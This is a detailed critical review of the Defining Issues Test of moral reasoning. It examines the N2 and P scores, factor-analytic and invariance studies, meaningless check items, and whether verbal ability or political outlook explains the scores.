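N2 was reliably better than the P score on the first three rows, which are about education and growth. The two indexes were about equal on comprehension and behaviour, and N2 was slightly worse on civil-libertarian attitudes. Rest and colleagues attribute the last result to these attitudes changing mainly between Stage 4 and postconventional thinking, a shift that the narrower P score captures better. N2 therefore improved most on the criteria that a test could also meet by measuring a taste for phrasing.

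Even N2's gain over P on educational groups looks smaller in the original results than in the summary. In one sample of nearly a thousand people, the reported statistics imply that educational level accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in P and 48 per cent in N2. In another sample, the figures were 38 and 47 per cent. The summary's rise from .85 to 1.29 is hard to reconcile with these differences. Because these two samples supply about half of all the participants, they also inflate the overall advantage Rest and colleagues report for N2 (.94 against .69).

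The DIT2 changed both the dilemmas and the scoring. Rest and colleagues gave the old and new versions to 200 people: 47 ninth-graders, 35 new college students, 65 college seniors and 53 students in graduate or professional school, most of them in dentistry. Mean N2 scores on the new test rose with each level of education, from 20.5 to 30.6, 40.4 and 53.3. N2 scores on the new test correlated .69 with educational level, compared with .62 for P scores on the old test. Internal consistency was .81 for the new test and .76 for the old one, although the new test has one fewer dilemma.

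Almost none of this improvement came from the new dilemmas. When Rest and colleagues applied N2 and their new checks for careless answers to the old dilemmas, the correlation with education was .68. With the old methods, it was .62 for either version. This surprised them because they had expected the updated dilemmas to help. The new checks probably helped because they discarded far fewer ninth-graders, which left more low scores in the sample, and a wider range of scores produces stronger correlations.

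The comparison shows that the DIT's results don't depend on Heinz or any other particular story. Scores on the two versions correlated at .79, and at .62 among people with the same level of education. But Rest's group wrote the new items to closely parallel the old ones, so if the old postconventional items appealed to people partly because of their abstract wording, the new ones probably do too.

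### Three schemas or one general preference

Factor analysis can test whether people's ratings fall into the three schemas of Rest's theory. It identifies sets of items where people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly.

Choi, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2*, analysed the ratings that 39,409 American undergraduates gave to 51 DIT2 items between 2000 and 2009. They compared two models. The first has three correlated factors, one for each schema. The second, a bi-factor model, keeps three factors but adds a general factor that can influence the ratings of every item.

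| Measure of fit | Benchmark | Three factors | Bi-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square residual | .08 or less | .10 | .08 |
| Standardised root mean square residual | .08 or less | .07 | .06 |
| Goodness of fit | .90 or more | .85 | .91 |
| Adjusted goodness of fit | .90 or more | .84 | .89 |

Choi and colleagues describe the fit of both models as acceptable, but by their own benchmarks the three-factor model fails on three of four measures and the bi-factor model narrowly fails on one. Some of the bi-factor model's advantage is also expected, because it has many more free parameters.

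The three-factor model still has some support, since all but four of the 51 items had a loading above .30 on the factor to which the theory assigns them. A loading is the correlation between an item and a factor, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains. These shares range from about 5 per cent for the weakest item to 31 per cent for the strongest. The ratings therefore reflect the schemas, but most of the variation in how students rate any one item has other sources.

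In the bi-factor model, all 14 postconventional items loaded on the general factor, at .34 to .57. Only two also had loadings above .30 on their own separate factor, and both came from the famine story. The postconventional schema had in effect become the general factor. Choi and colleagues interpret this factor as overall moral judgment, which would fit Rest's view that people develop gradually rather than jumping from one stage to the next.

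Five items from the two lower schemas also loaded above .30 on the general factor. Choi and colleagues found that these items shared a concern for other people's welfare, rights and responsibilities. They suggest that the wording may have contributed to the loadings by introducing ideas somewhat more advanced than each item's schema. One of the five, a maintaining-norms item about a person's rights in relation to the community, correlated .23 with N2. The N2 formula does not use ratings of maintaining-norms items, so it did not create this correlation.

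These students may have recognised principled reasoning in an item that the test's designers had assigned to too low a stage, or they may have responded to the language of rights wherever it appeared. Items on the DIT2 that share an idea usually share vocabulary too, so factor analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shows which items people rate alike, but not why.

### The short test and comparisons between groups

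The bDIT replaces rating and ranking with multiple choice. After each of three dilemmas, the respondent answers eight questions by picking the most important of three considerations, one from each schema. After the Heinz story, for example, she may have to choose among a loving husband's natural feelings, upholding the community's laws, and the values that will govern how people treat each other. Her P score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which she picks the postconventional option, so random answers would score about 33.

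Choi, Han and colleagues, in *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, gave the bDIT to 353 college students. Those who took it in the laboratory needed six and a half minutes on average, where the original takes at least twenty. The reliability coefficient was .74. Scores correlated .71 with P scores on the three-dilemma form of the original DIT, and .87 after a correction for measurement error. (The reliabilities they report would in fact give about .93.)

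Both results partly reflect reuse of the same items. The bDIT uses only two items per schema in each story and combines them in every possible way, so each item appears in four of the eight questions. Someone who likes the sound of a sentence can choose it four times, which makes her answers consistent whether or not she understands it. The bDIT also takes its items from the same three stories as the original, so the correlation between the two tests is partly a correlation of the items with themselves.

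Choi and colleagues then tested the questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups answer an item differently despite having the same overall score. The largest difference was on a question where women had about twice the odds of choosing the postconventional option as men with the same total (*p* = .01), but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 81 men in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

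*Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders* (Han, 2023) extended the comparison to politics and religion, using answers from a larger sample of more than 1,400 students at a public university in the southern United States. It compared men with women, Republicans with Democrats and independents, and Catholics with evangelical and other Protestants, among other groups. Each group had at least 100 members.

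Han tested measurement invariance by fitting the same statistical model to every group and making it stricter step by step:

1. The same items have to belong to the same factors in every group.
2. Each item has to be equally strongly related to its factor.
3. People at the same level of the underlying attribute have to give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.
4. The variation that the factors leave unexplained has to be equal as well.

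Comparing average scores requires the third condition. The bDIT met all four conditions for gender, politics and religion, because the fit did not worsen by more than the accepted limits at any step. Some questions showed statistically significant differences between groups, but none of these differences reached the thresholds for practical importance (.02 for added explained variance and .10 for the change in the estimated effect of the attribute).

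This is evidence against one kind of bias. If a few questions had especially appealed to Democrats, or had put off evangelicals for reasons unrelated to the attribute being measured, Han's analysis should have detected them. Han's results may not apply to the longer tests, and he recommends similar studies of them. It is therefore still unclear whether women's higher DIT2 scores reflect a difference in reasoning.

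Invariance also does not show which attribute the test measures. The analysis estimates each person's level of the attribute from their answers to the test itself, then tests whether those answers relate to that level in the same way in every group. If the bDIT measured a taste for abstract phrasing, and this taste affected Republicans' and Democrats' answers in the same way, the test would still be invariant.

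The method can even miss political bias that is spread evenly across the questions. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican reason equally well, but the wording of every postconventional option makes the Democrat ten percentage points more likely to choose it. Her P score will be about ten points higher than his. An analysis that matches people on their scores will compare her with Republicans who scored as high as she did, and no question will look unfair, because the bias is the same in all of them.

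Evidence that the test measures moral development has to come from outside the test. In *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) expected people under stress to fall back on simpler, self-focused reasoning, because stress impairs working memory and flexible thinking. In their survey, people who reported more stress chose more personal-interest options on the bDIT. This fits the view that postconventional choices take mental effort. But the effort might go into weighing the principle or merely into reading an abstract sentence, which is much harder to understand than the personal-interest option about a loving husband.

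## Effects of wording, length and impressive nonsense on human ratings

Statements of higher-stage reasoning tend to be more abstract and complex than lower-stage ones, so respondents may choose them because they sound more formal and educated.

Besides being more impersonal, the three postconventional-looking items in the famine story are worded neutrally, and the one about the total good even ends with "or not?". Two of the lower-stage items, however, are leading questions: isn't it only natural for a loving father to steal, and shouldn't the community's laws be upheld? A respondent who dislikes leading questions might mark both down, which would leave more room for postconventional items among her top four.

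### How one word can change a rating

An experiment in *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* (2021) tested how far the wording of a moral statement affects people's agreement with it. The 153 participants, recruited online, rated 15 statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some read versions with words such as "always", for example that it is always wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Others read milder versions, for example that this is sometimes wrong.

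The absolute wording lowered agreement with the statements about harm and fairness among people who don't think in terms of strict moral rules. Participants one standard deviation below the average in their belief in such rules gave a mean rating of 4.36 out of 6 with the absolute wording and 4.82 with the milder one. Participants with a strong belief in rules rated both versions similarly. The wording had no significant effect on agreement with the statements about loyalty, authority and purity.

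Questionnaires that measure belief in strict rules often use words like "never" and "always", so a person could get a low score partly because she dislikes absolute language. But these words also change what a statement claims. Someone who thinks unequal inheritance is usually wrong should agree with a statement that it is "usually wrong" and reject one that it is "always wrong". The difference in her ratings would show that she had read carefully, not that she dislikes absolute language.

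Changing the wording of a moral statement usually changes its meaning slightly, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the wording or the argument. One solution is to use sentences that sound impressive but mean nothing. If people rank those highly, they can't be responding to an argument.

### Meaningless items on the DIT

Rest and colleagues recognize that some respondents might choose items for their complex syntax, special wording or lofty sound. They call this an "alien test-taking set", meaning a way of answering that ignores the instructions. They accept that such a respondent's scores reflect a preference for a style and not her moral judgment. Because they know of no way to correct the scores, they discard all her answers.

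The DIT includes five meaningless items, spread through the test, to detect these respondents. The famine story evidently contains one: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" It has scholarly words and the grammar of a philosophical question, but no meaning.

Respondents get points for ranking meaningless items on the same scale as postconventional ones, from 4 for first place down to 1 for fourth. The standard checks, which Rest's group used with the original DIT, disqualify a respondent who gets 8 or more points from meaningless items over the whole test, for example by ranking one first in each of two stories. The "new checks" that came with the DIT2 disqualify a respondent only for getting more than 10 points.

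The scoring program also runs three other checks. It counts the times a respondent rates her top-ranked item lower than another item, as people who mark the sheet at random often do. It also checks for missing answers and for respondents who give nearly every item the same rating. The table shows both sets of rules and the share of the 200 people in the DIT2 study whom each set removed.

| | Standard checks | New checks |
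|---|---|---|
| Points for meaningless items | 8 or more | More than 10 |
| Ratings that contradict ranks | More than 8 on one dilemma, or some on more than two dilemmas | Weighted total above 200 (maximum 600) |
| Missing answers | Two whole stories | More than 3 ratings in each of two stories, or more than 6 ranks |
| Identical ratings | More than 8 items in more than one story | 11 items in two or more stories |
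| All respondents discarded | 23% | 4% |
| Ninth-graders discarded | 58% | 11% |
| Graduate and professional students discarded | 8% | 2% |

The standard checks removed more than half of the 47 ninth-graders who took the original test, so their mean P score of 23.0 comes from only about 20 students, presumably the more careful readers. The new checks keep most of the others, which makes the sample more representative but may let in more people who did not follow the items.

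Rest and colleagues set the new limit for inconsistency by trial and error. They made fake answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others with the marks arranged in shapes such as a Christmas tree. They then looked for a limit strict enough to reject all the fakes without weakening the correlations they expected from a valid test. This is a sensible way to catch careless respondents. But because they chose the limit partly to preserve those correlations, the correlations are not independent evidence that the new checks keep the right people.

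The faked answer sheets that Rest and colleagues describe also don't include one from someone who read every item and chose the ones that sounded most impressive. Her ratings could match her rankings perfectly, so only the meaningless items could reveal how she chose.

### What the meaningless items catch and miss

We can estimate how often the cut-offs would catch a person who chooses items only by how grand they sound. Suppose that each of five stories has one meaningless item and three postconventional ones, and that these four sound the grandest. If she ranks them as her top four in random order, the meaningless item is equally likely to earn 4, 3, 2 or 1 points in each story, and her average total is 12.5. She has a 98 per cent chance of scoring at least 8 points, which fails the standard check, and a 78 per cent chance of scoring more than 10, which fails the new one.

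The new checks discarded only 8 of 200 people for all four reasons combined, and they would have discarded many more if many respondents had chosen items purely by sound. Even if all eight failed because of meaningless items, people who chose this way are unlikely to have made up more than about 5 per cent of the sample. Rest and colleagues also report that, over 25 years, most discarded respondents failed the check for inconsistent ratings and ranks. This is evidence against the crudest form of the objection, because few people seem to choose meaningless items just because they sound impressive.

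The safeguard fails if the respondent likes grand sentences but notices when one makes no sense. Suppose she ranks the four grand sentences highest in every story but always puts the meaningless one fourth. She collects only 5 points for meaningless sentences over the five stories, well under both cut-offs. Her P score is 90, the highest these stories allow. A respondent who understood and endorsed each principle could give the same ranks.

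Recognising nonsense takes much less understanding than following a principle. A reader can reject the famine item just by knowing that "epitome" doesn't go with "eating", without being able to explain why the basis of social cooperation should matter to a hungry family. Rejecting it does require a decent vocabulary, because a reader who doesn't know the word "epitome" may suspect that the sentence is profound. The check may therefore remove inexperienced readers who like lofty language but keep educated readers who also like it.

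The famine item also sounds impressive in a different way from the postconventional items. It uses rare words, while they use fairly ordinary ones that people associate with serious moral discussion, such as "values", "society" and "claim". Someone drawn to those words has no reason to choose a sentence about the epitome of eating. A closer imitation would be something like "Do the values of a society claim cooperation from its most basic good?" A respondent who ranked this highly would be responding to the same words that may attract her to the real items.

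The new cut-off can also miss people who only sometimes choose items for how they sound. A respondent could rank a meaningless item first in two stories and third in another, or third in all five, and score only 10 points. Her other answers would still be counted as a measure of her moral judgment.

### Controlling for difficult language

Another way to test the objection is to remove differences in language from meaningful statements and see whether people still prefer the higher-stage ones. Walker, de Vries and Bichard did this in their 1984 study, which Boom and colleagues describe.

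Walker and his co-workers asked participants to compare pairs of statements from five stages, because earlier experiments had left some stages out. They measured each participant's own stage with a Kohlberg interview. They also measured the highest stage at which each participant understood the statements, so they could separate the comparisons that participants understood well enough from those they did not. Participants valued higher-stage statements more, and this order held after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the language.

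This result matters because a preference for difficult sentences should have disappeared once difficulty no longer varied with stage. But controlling for difficulty doesn't remove the appeal of easy sentences that sound noble. "Everyone has the same right to live" uses only common words, yet it sounds nobler than "He would miss his wife".

### Sorting statements of similar length

Boom and colleagues ran a larger test in 2001, with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students. They based their theory on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea of "reflective abstraction", a process in which people come to see the limits of their own way of thinking. For example, a person at Stage 3 judges actions by the expectations of those close to her. Once she realises that everyone else does the same with their own circle, she can see why a society also needs rules that apply across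 circles. If development works like this, people should recognise reasoning from stages they have left behind as inadequate, even when it supports a verdict they agree with. They should have much more trouble ordering reasoning from stages they have not yet reached.

The statements came from Colby and Kohlberg's scoring manual, which takes its examples from real interviews. Each participant sorted three sets of nine statements. One set contained reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, another contained reasons to steal it, and the third was about keeping a promise. Every set had one statement for each of the five stages and each of the four steps in between, such as Stage 3/4.

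All nine statements in a set supported the same action, so a participant's verdict on the theft could not explain how she ordered them. Boom and colleagues also adapted the statements to similar lengths. In the set against stealing, for instance, they averaged 74 characters, with a standard deviation of 3. The researchers scored each statement for sentence complexity, and the scores did not correlate significantly with stage in any set.

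Participants had to sort the statements from "simplistic" to "high-minded" and wise, whether or not they agreed with the action. A ranking that matched Kohlberg's order exactly would have a correlation of 1 with it, and random rankings would average 0. The table shows the mean correlation over the three sets and the stage up to which each sample put the statements in a clear order.

| Sample | People | Mean age | Mean correlation with Kohlberg's order | Clear order up to |
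|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | .34 | Stage 3 |
| Russian grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | .42 | Stage 3 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | .53 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | .59 | Stage 4 |

With nine statements, a correlation of .59 means that a statement typically ended up about 2.3 places from its position in Kohlberg's theory. For the Russian eighth-graders, the youngest students, the distance was about 3 places, only a little better than the 3.7 or so expected from random sorting.

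Individuals varied a great deal, and only 2 of the 749 participants gave the same ranking in all three sets. Boom and colleagues accept that much of this noise is inevitable when people react to ready-made statements, because they interpret them differently, and that the effect of moral development will show only with large numbers of participants. A few preference ratings may therefore be unreliable for assessing one person.

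The averages could also have hidden a different order that participants agreed on. Boom and colleagues looked for one with correspondence analysis, which places the stages on a scale to maximize the average correlation. If students had shared a different order, the analysis would have put the stages in that order. It raised the average correlation for the 1998 Dutch students from .59 to .68, but mostly by changing the distances between stages. The best-fitting order from Stage 1 to Stage 4 was still Kohlberg's.

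### How well the study controlled for style

The sorting study is good evidence that people do not order moral statements by length, but its evidence on complexity is weaker. Boom and colleagues report only that no correlation between complexity and stage was significant. With nine statements in a set, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so complexity could have correlated with stage at .5 or even .6 without reaching significance.

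Length and sentence complexity don't measure how abstract or prestigious the words are. In the set against stealing, the manual classifies the Stage 1 statement under blame and the Stage 5 statement under maintaining equity. Boom and colleagues kept such differences in content as small as the manual allowed and found that they had no systematic effect. In the set in favour of stealing, the statements at Stages 3, 3/4 and 5 all appeal to human dignity and autonomy, so raters could not order those three by theme alone, but statements on the same theme can still differ in how learned they sound.

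The instructions may have encouraged people to sort the statements by style, since a participant asked which statement is most "high-minded" might reasonably choose the one that sounds most elevated. Boom and colleagues avoided asking which statement was most moral because the Dutch word *moreel* sounds old-fashioned to students. Their wording suits a study of whether people recognise more sophisticated reasoning, but asking which reason is best would be a stricter test of the objection that people respond to style.

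A taste for elevated language would still not easily explain some of the results. Students who scored higher on the Sociomoral Reflection Objective Measure, another test of moral development, followed Kohlberg's order more closely. When Boom and colleagues used that test to divide the participants with usable scores into three main groups, the average correlation with Kohlberg's order was .33 in the group at about Stage 2/3, .48 at Stage 3 and .62 at Stage 3/4. The more advanced groups also got the order right further up the stages. If participants just preferred elevated language, there would be no obvious reason for the correct part of the order to end at a different stage in each group.

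However, the test they used to form the groups is itself partly a preference task. For each question, respondents mark which of four answers are close to the one they would give, and which is closest. Some students could do well on both tasks because they are more sensitive to the language of moral discussion. The comparison between samples has a similar weakness, because the Dutch and Russian students differed in country and education as well as age. The Dutch students also saw the statements on a computer in random order, while the Russian students sorted paper cards that came in a fixed order.

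### Weak evidence at the top stages

On average, the Dutch students did not reliably rank Stage 5 statements above Stage 4 ones, and they ranked Stage 4/5 statements lower than the theory predicts. Boom and colleagues have no explanation for this low ranking, but they note that Kohlberg had once introduced a relativistic "Stage 4½" to account for an apparent setback in development at the same point. The Russian students stopped distinguishing reliably between statements at a lower stage, Stage 3.

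A high average correlation over all nine statements is very weak evidence that people recognise postconventional reasoning as better, because mistakes among neighbouring statements barely lower it. A student who ordered everything below Stage 4 perfectly but arranged the Stage 4, 4/5 and 5 statements at random would still produce a ranking that correlated about .97 with Kohlberg's on average. If she arranged all five statements from Stage 3 upwards at random, the average would still be .83.

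Boom and colleagues expected the order to level off above a person's own stage, since people should have trouble ranking reasoning from higher stages. This expectation comes from a model that Boom and Molenaar applied to DIT ratings in 1989, in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*. In this model, a person's rating of each stage below her own is most closely related to her ratings of the neighbouring stages, but she rates all statements from above her own stage in much the same way.

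The levelling off therefore supports the theory's claims about the lower stages but leaves its claims about the higher ones largely untested. Perhaps the Dutch students had not reached Stage 5 and could not yet see what made its arguments better. Stage 5 statements may also owe some of their usual appeal to more impressive language, and lose that part of their appeal when researchers make the statements more alike. The sorting study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

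This uncertainty affects the P score. Suppose two respondents pick the same four items in every story, two at Stage 4 and two postconventional. The respondent who ranks the postconventional items first and second earns 7 points per story and a P score of 70, while the one who ranks them third and fourth earns 3 points per story and a P score of 30. The 40-point difference comes entirely from how they order Stage 4 and postconventional statements, and the Dutch students showed no reliable order between these two types.

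The problem affects N2 somewhat less, because its ratings component compares postconventional items with personal-interest items from Stages 2 and 3, and the Dutch students placed Stage 5 statements clearly above those. But the other half of N2 is the P score, which still has the problem.

The DIT's items have not been controlled in the same way. Boom and colleagues point out that Rest's group preferred statements that people had often used in pilot research, even if this meant balancing the items less carefully against one another. The DIT items also cover a much wider range of topics. The way people ordered closely matched statements up to Stage 4 makes it unlikely that style explains all of their DIT choices, but it doesn't show how much style contributes.

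In the DIT2 study, the largest difference in P scores between successive education groups was between college seniors, who averaged 33.7 on the original test, and graduate and professional students, who averaged 53.9. New college students averaged 28.7, only about five points below the seniors. Boom and colleagues had no group comparable to the graduate and professional students. They say that firmer conclusions about the highest stages would require an older and more morally mature sample, but that such people may be hard to find without first using a written test to select them. If researchers used the DIT for this, they might select people who like abstract moral language and then take their preference for Stage 5 statements as evidence that those statements contain better reasoning.

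## Verbal ability and political outlook as rival explanations

Critics have argued that the DIT's P score mostly measures either verbal ability or political outlook. People who read abstract prose easily may have an advantage on the test regardless of how they reason about morality. So may people on the political left, if the postconventional items sound like their side's view of law and authority. Either attribute could produce some of the evidence for the test's validity. Good readers tend to stay in education longer and do better on comprehension tasks, and people who care about civil liberties are likely to choose statements about rights.

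### Gifted adolescents who outscored college students

The psychologist David Lykken wondered in 1991 whether many of the interesting findings about Kohlberg's stages would survive if researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) examined this question for the DIT in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* In two independent studies, adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent of intellectual ability scored higher on the test than peers of average ability and college freshmen four to five years older.

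Rest's group attributes growth in DIT scores to education and a stimulating life. The gifted children's lead over the freshmen is hard to reconcile with this view, because the freshmen had had several more years of both. A defender of the test could answer that some children develop faster, and that nobody distrusts a mathematics test when a gifted 14-year-old outscores an undergraduate.

Sanders and her co-authors therefore looked for the source of the advantage, which appeared to be verbal ability and not any of the other psychological variables they examined. They had set out to test whether the DIT was distinct from conventional measures of verbal ability, and could not confirm that it was. They advised researchers to measure verbal ability whenever they study moral reasoning or use tests of creativity, ego development or self-actualisation.

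Verbal ability might raise a DIT score by improving moral reasoning. A good reader understands more of the arguments she meets in class and in books, and may reason better as a result, in which case her high score would be accurate. But she might score higher just because she finds the postconventional items easier to read and recognises their vocabulary. Rest and colleagues say that the DIT requires at least the reading level of a 12-year-old, but a person can read every word of a question about the basis of social cooperation and still understand little of it.

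Controlling for verbal ability removes both effects. The gifted adolescents' advantage may have come from verbal ability whether or not they understood moral arguments better than the freshmen. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to ask both groups to paraphrase the items they ranked highest.

### What verbal ability leaves unexplained

Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. Rest and colleagues summarise the review as concluding that DIT scores predict the seven validity criteria beyond what verbal ability or general intelligence predicts. That can't be true of all seven, because one of them is the test's own reliability, which isn't an outcome that scores could predict. The claim about the other six is still important, because Sanders and her co-authors had mainly explained why one group scored higher than another, whereas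 the review tested whether scores are still informative among people of equal verbal ability.

Moral comprehension is the most important outcome here. We can reuse the earlier calculation for schooling to find how strong the effect of verbal ability would have to be to explain the DIT's link with comprehension. We again assume that the DIT and the comprehension test correlate .65, and that verbal ability is equally related to both. The table shows the correlation that would remain among people with the same verbal ability.

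| Assumed correlation of verbal ability with each test | Remaining correlation between the DIT and comprehension |
|---|---|
| .40 | .58 |
| .50 | .53 |
| .60 | .45 |
| .70 | .31 |
| .80 | .03 |

Verbal ability would explain the whole link between the DIT and the comprehension test only if it correlated about .80 with each. The DIT's test-retest correlation is also about .80, so the DIT would then be practically a verbal test. This is unlikely, but the case against verbal ability as the full explanation is weaker in groups of similar people. In the sample of 96 adults in their late twenties, the DIT and comprehension correlated only .34, so verbal ability could explain the whole link by correlating .58 with each.

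Evidence that the DIT predicts outcomes beyond verbal ability also depends on how well researchers measured verbal ability. Suppose that true verbal ability correlates .60 with both the DIT and some outcome, and that the DIT has no other connection with the outcome. The DIT and the outcome would still correlate .36. Controlling for a perfect verbal test would reduce this correlation to zero, but controlling for a test with a reliability of .70 would leave a correlation of .14, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 200 people. A researcher could easily mistake it for a contribution of moral judgment. Small increments over a short vocabulary test are therefore weak evidence, while large ones are hard to explain as measurement error.

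The choice of outcome also affects what a study can show. Thoma, Derryberry and Narvaez returned to the subject in 2009 with data on socio-political outcomes. If DIT scores predict political attitudes among people of equal verbal ability, they reflect more than verbal ability, but they might reflect political outlook. The DIT might still be a reading test if its scores predict comprehension among people with the same politics. A convincing study has to control for verbal ability and political outlook together.

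### The case that the P score measures politics

In 1983 the British psychologist Nicholas Emler, with Renwick and Malone, argued that Kohlberg's distinction between conventional and principled reasoning is really political. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) quotes them as saying, "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing." On this view, adults with low P scores recognise principled arguments but choose others because they see themselves as conservatives, so their scores do not reflect a failure to develop. People on the left choose items that present them as critics of the established order.

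No one in the dispute denies that DIT scores correlate with political attitudes. Narvaez and colleagues cite a review of 37 statistically significant associations between the DIT and liberal attitudes, most of them correlations of .40 to .60. Rest and colleagues treat such correlations as one of their criteria for the test's validity, while Emler would treat them as evidence that it measures politics. The size of the correlation can't show which interpretation is right unless it is so high that the two measures are interchangeable or so low that they are unrelated.

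Rest's group explains the link between moral reasoning and politics by a change in people's attitude to authority. People who reason from established norms tend to support authorities without question, while postconventional thinkers hold authorities to account and support only practices that serve the community's shared ideals. Liberal positions therefore usually suit postconventional thinkers better. Rest and colleagues argue that moral development and politics are still distinct, just as height and weight are distinct even though tall people tend to be heavier.

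The comparison with height and weight assumes that moral reasoning and political outlook are distinct, which is what has to be shown. We know that height and weight are distinct because we measure them separately, one with a tape measure and the other with a scale. The Defining Issues Test (DIT) gives a single score, and the question is whether that score reflects anything besides political outlook.

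Defenders of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) argue more convincingly that both the left and the right have crude and sophisticated forms. They cite the McCarthyism of the 1950s and the left-wing "political correctness" of the 1980s as examples of each side's injustices, and their broad definition of postconventional thinking includes conservative philosophers. This shows that conservatives can reason from principles, but not that the DIT gives them a chance to demonstrate it. For that, its postconventional items would have to include principles that conservatives favour, such as the idea that long-standing customs may protect people whom reformers overlook.

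Rest and colleagues' own account of "left" and "right" makes political outlook a serious rival explanation. They trace the terms to the eighteenth-century French assembly, where those on the right sided with the king and established authority, and those on the left held that the courts could examine laws and reject bad ones. They describe moral development in similar terms, as a shift from deferring to authority to judging laws by their purpose. Even if this shift is an advance in moral reasoning, items that capture it will tend to appeal to the left.

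In *Moral Judgment, Personality, and Attitude to Authority in Early and Late Adolescence*, Quintana and colleagues found no relation between adolescents' moral reasoning on the DIT and their attitudes to mothers, fathers, the police or the government. Adolescents with more conservative political attitudes did have lower DIT scores. This complicates the explanation in terms of authority, because if moral development changed people's politics by changing how they saw authority, we might expect it to change their view of the police too. However, a person can want to hold the police to account without disliking them, and many of these adolescents may not yet have reached the shift that Rest's group describes.

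### Answering as somebody else

Emler, Renwick and Malone tested their claim by having students take the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a radical or a conservative would answer. Right-wing and moderate students raised their P scores when they answered as a radical. Conservative students should have been unable to do this if their own scores were low because they had not developed postconventional reasoning.

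*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (1989) reported a second experiment with a similar design in a different political setting. In it, 75 politically active students and graduates completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. The results again seemed to support Emler's interpretation, but political activists should be unusually good at this task because they regularly hear their opponents' arguments.

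An older study of faking had seemed more favourable to the DIT. McGeorge found in 1975 that people could lower their scores when he asked them to fake a bad result, but could not raise them when he asked them to fake a good one. Rest's group could take this as a sign that respondents already choose the best reasons they can recognise.

The findings are compatible because the instruction to answer as a radical is much more specific than the instruction to answer well. A conservative may believe that upholding the law is the best reason in the famine story, and so rank it first when trying to look good, but also know that a radical would prefer the item about laws that obstruct people's basic claims. This fits Emler's view that people recognise the postconventional items as belonging to a political outlook. It doesn't show that they understand those items, since a student can look for statements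 critical of the law without being able to explain them.

The experiment counts against reading the P score as a measure of capacity. The conservative students' original scores understated their capacity if they already understood the postconventional items, and their new scores overstated it if they identified those items only by their political slant.

Barnett, Evens and Rest published a study of faking on the DIT in 1995. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James replied in 1998, still maintaining that the scores largely reflect respondents' political identities. In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accepted that political reasoning and moral judgment overlap, and that the 1998 research clearly showed that DIT scores change when researchers change how respondents approach the test. But they argued that this finding provided no direct evidence about the test's validity.

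A score can be raised on request without measuring only politics. People can fake their answers to a depression questionnaire when asked, but it may still detect depression in those who answer honestly. Suppose two equally conservative women take the DIT. Answering as themselves, one has a P score of 25 and the other 45, and both score 55 when they answer as radicals. The experiment shows that both can raise their scores, but not why their honest scores differed by 20 points. Politics can't explain that difference, because the women are equally conservative.

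The phrase "no direct evidence" is too weak a concession. People can raise their P scores by taking on a political role, but they can't raise their scores on a vocabulary test by answering as a professor would, because they would still need to know the words. The DIT therefore resembles an attitude questionnaire more than a test of ability. Thoma and colleagues can still defend it as a measure of which reasons people prefer when they answer honestly, but they can't infer from a low score that the respondent can't reason at a higher level.

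To show that the P score measured only politics, Emler would need to find that it did not correlate with education or comprehension among people with the same political outlook. The published figures make this very unlikely for education. Education accounts for 30 per cent or more of the variance in P scores in mixed samples, which amounts to a correlation of about .55. The correlations between P scores and political attitudes are typically no higher than .65. For politics to explain the whole effect of education, political outlook and years of schooling would therefore have to correlate at about .84. Education does correlate with some liberal attitudes, but far less strongly. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples, and the educational ones include schoolchildren, whereas Emler's claim was about adults.

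### Two congregations in Minnesota

Narvaez, Getz and colleagues measured moral judgment and ideology separately, then combined them to predict people's opinions. They chose two churches in the same neighbourhood of the Twin Cities, each with about 300 members. One was a United Church of Christ congregation with a liberal reputation, and the other was a conservative American Baptist congregation. They mailed questionnaires to 100 members of each church, and 167 people returned them.

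Besides the DIT, members completed a 15-item measure of literal Christian belief and placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The outcome measure was a scale of 40 statements about civil liberties, on subjects such as abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. Ten were platitudes that nearly everyone accepts. The other 30 were controversial, such as the claim that certain books should be banned if their authors had taken part in "un-American activities".

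Moral judgment, religious ideology and political identity together correlated .79 with opinions on these issues, accounting for 62 per cent of the variance. Narvaez and colleagues found a similar result when they applied the formula they had developed for the churches to a secular sample. They conclude that moral judgment can't be reduced to ideology, and that people develop moral concepts and absorb their culture's ideology at the same time, with each process influencing the other.

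A high combined correlation doesn't show this, because several imperfect measures of one attribute also predict better together than any of them does alone. If all four measures reflected a single liberal–conservative dimension, the DIT and the two ideology measures might each correlate .65 with that dimension, and the civil-liberties scale .95. The first three would then each correlate .62 with the civil-liberties scale, and together they would correlate .79 with it. The result from the churches is therefore what we could expect if the DIT were just another measure of politics.

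The outcome scale makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Getz tested 112 controversial statements on two groups, one with a reputation for defending civil liberties and the other for defending them selectively, and kept the 30 that divided the groups most. Such a scale should be very sensitive to ideology. Political identity, however, was measured with a single question. Narvaez and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a longer list of policy questions would have repeated the outcome scale. But one question measures political outlook imprecisely, and the DIT could appear to add something just by capturing the parts of that outlook the question missed.

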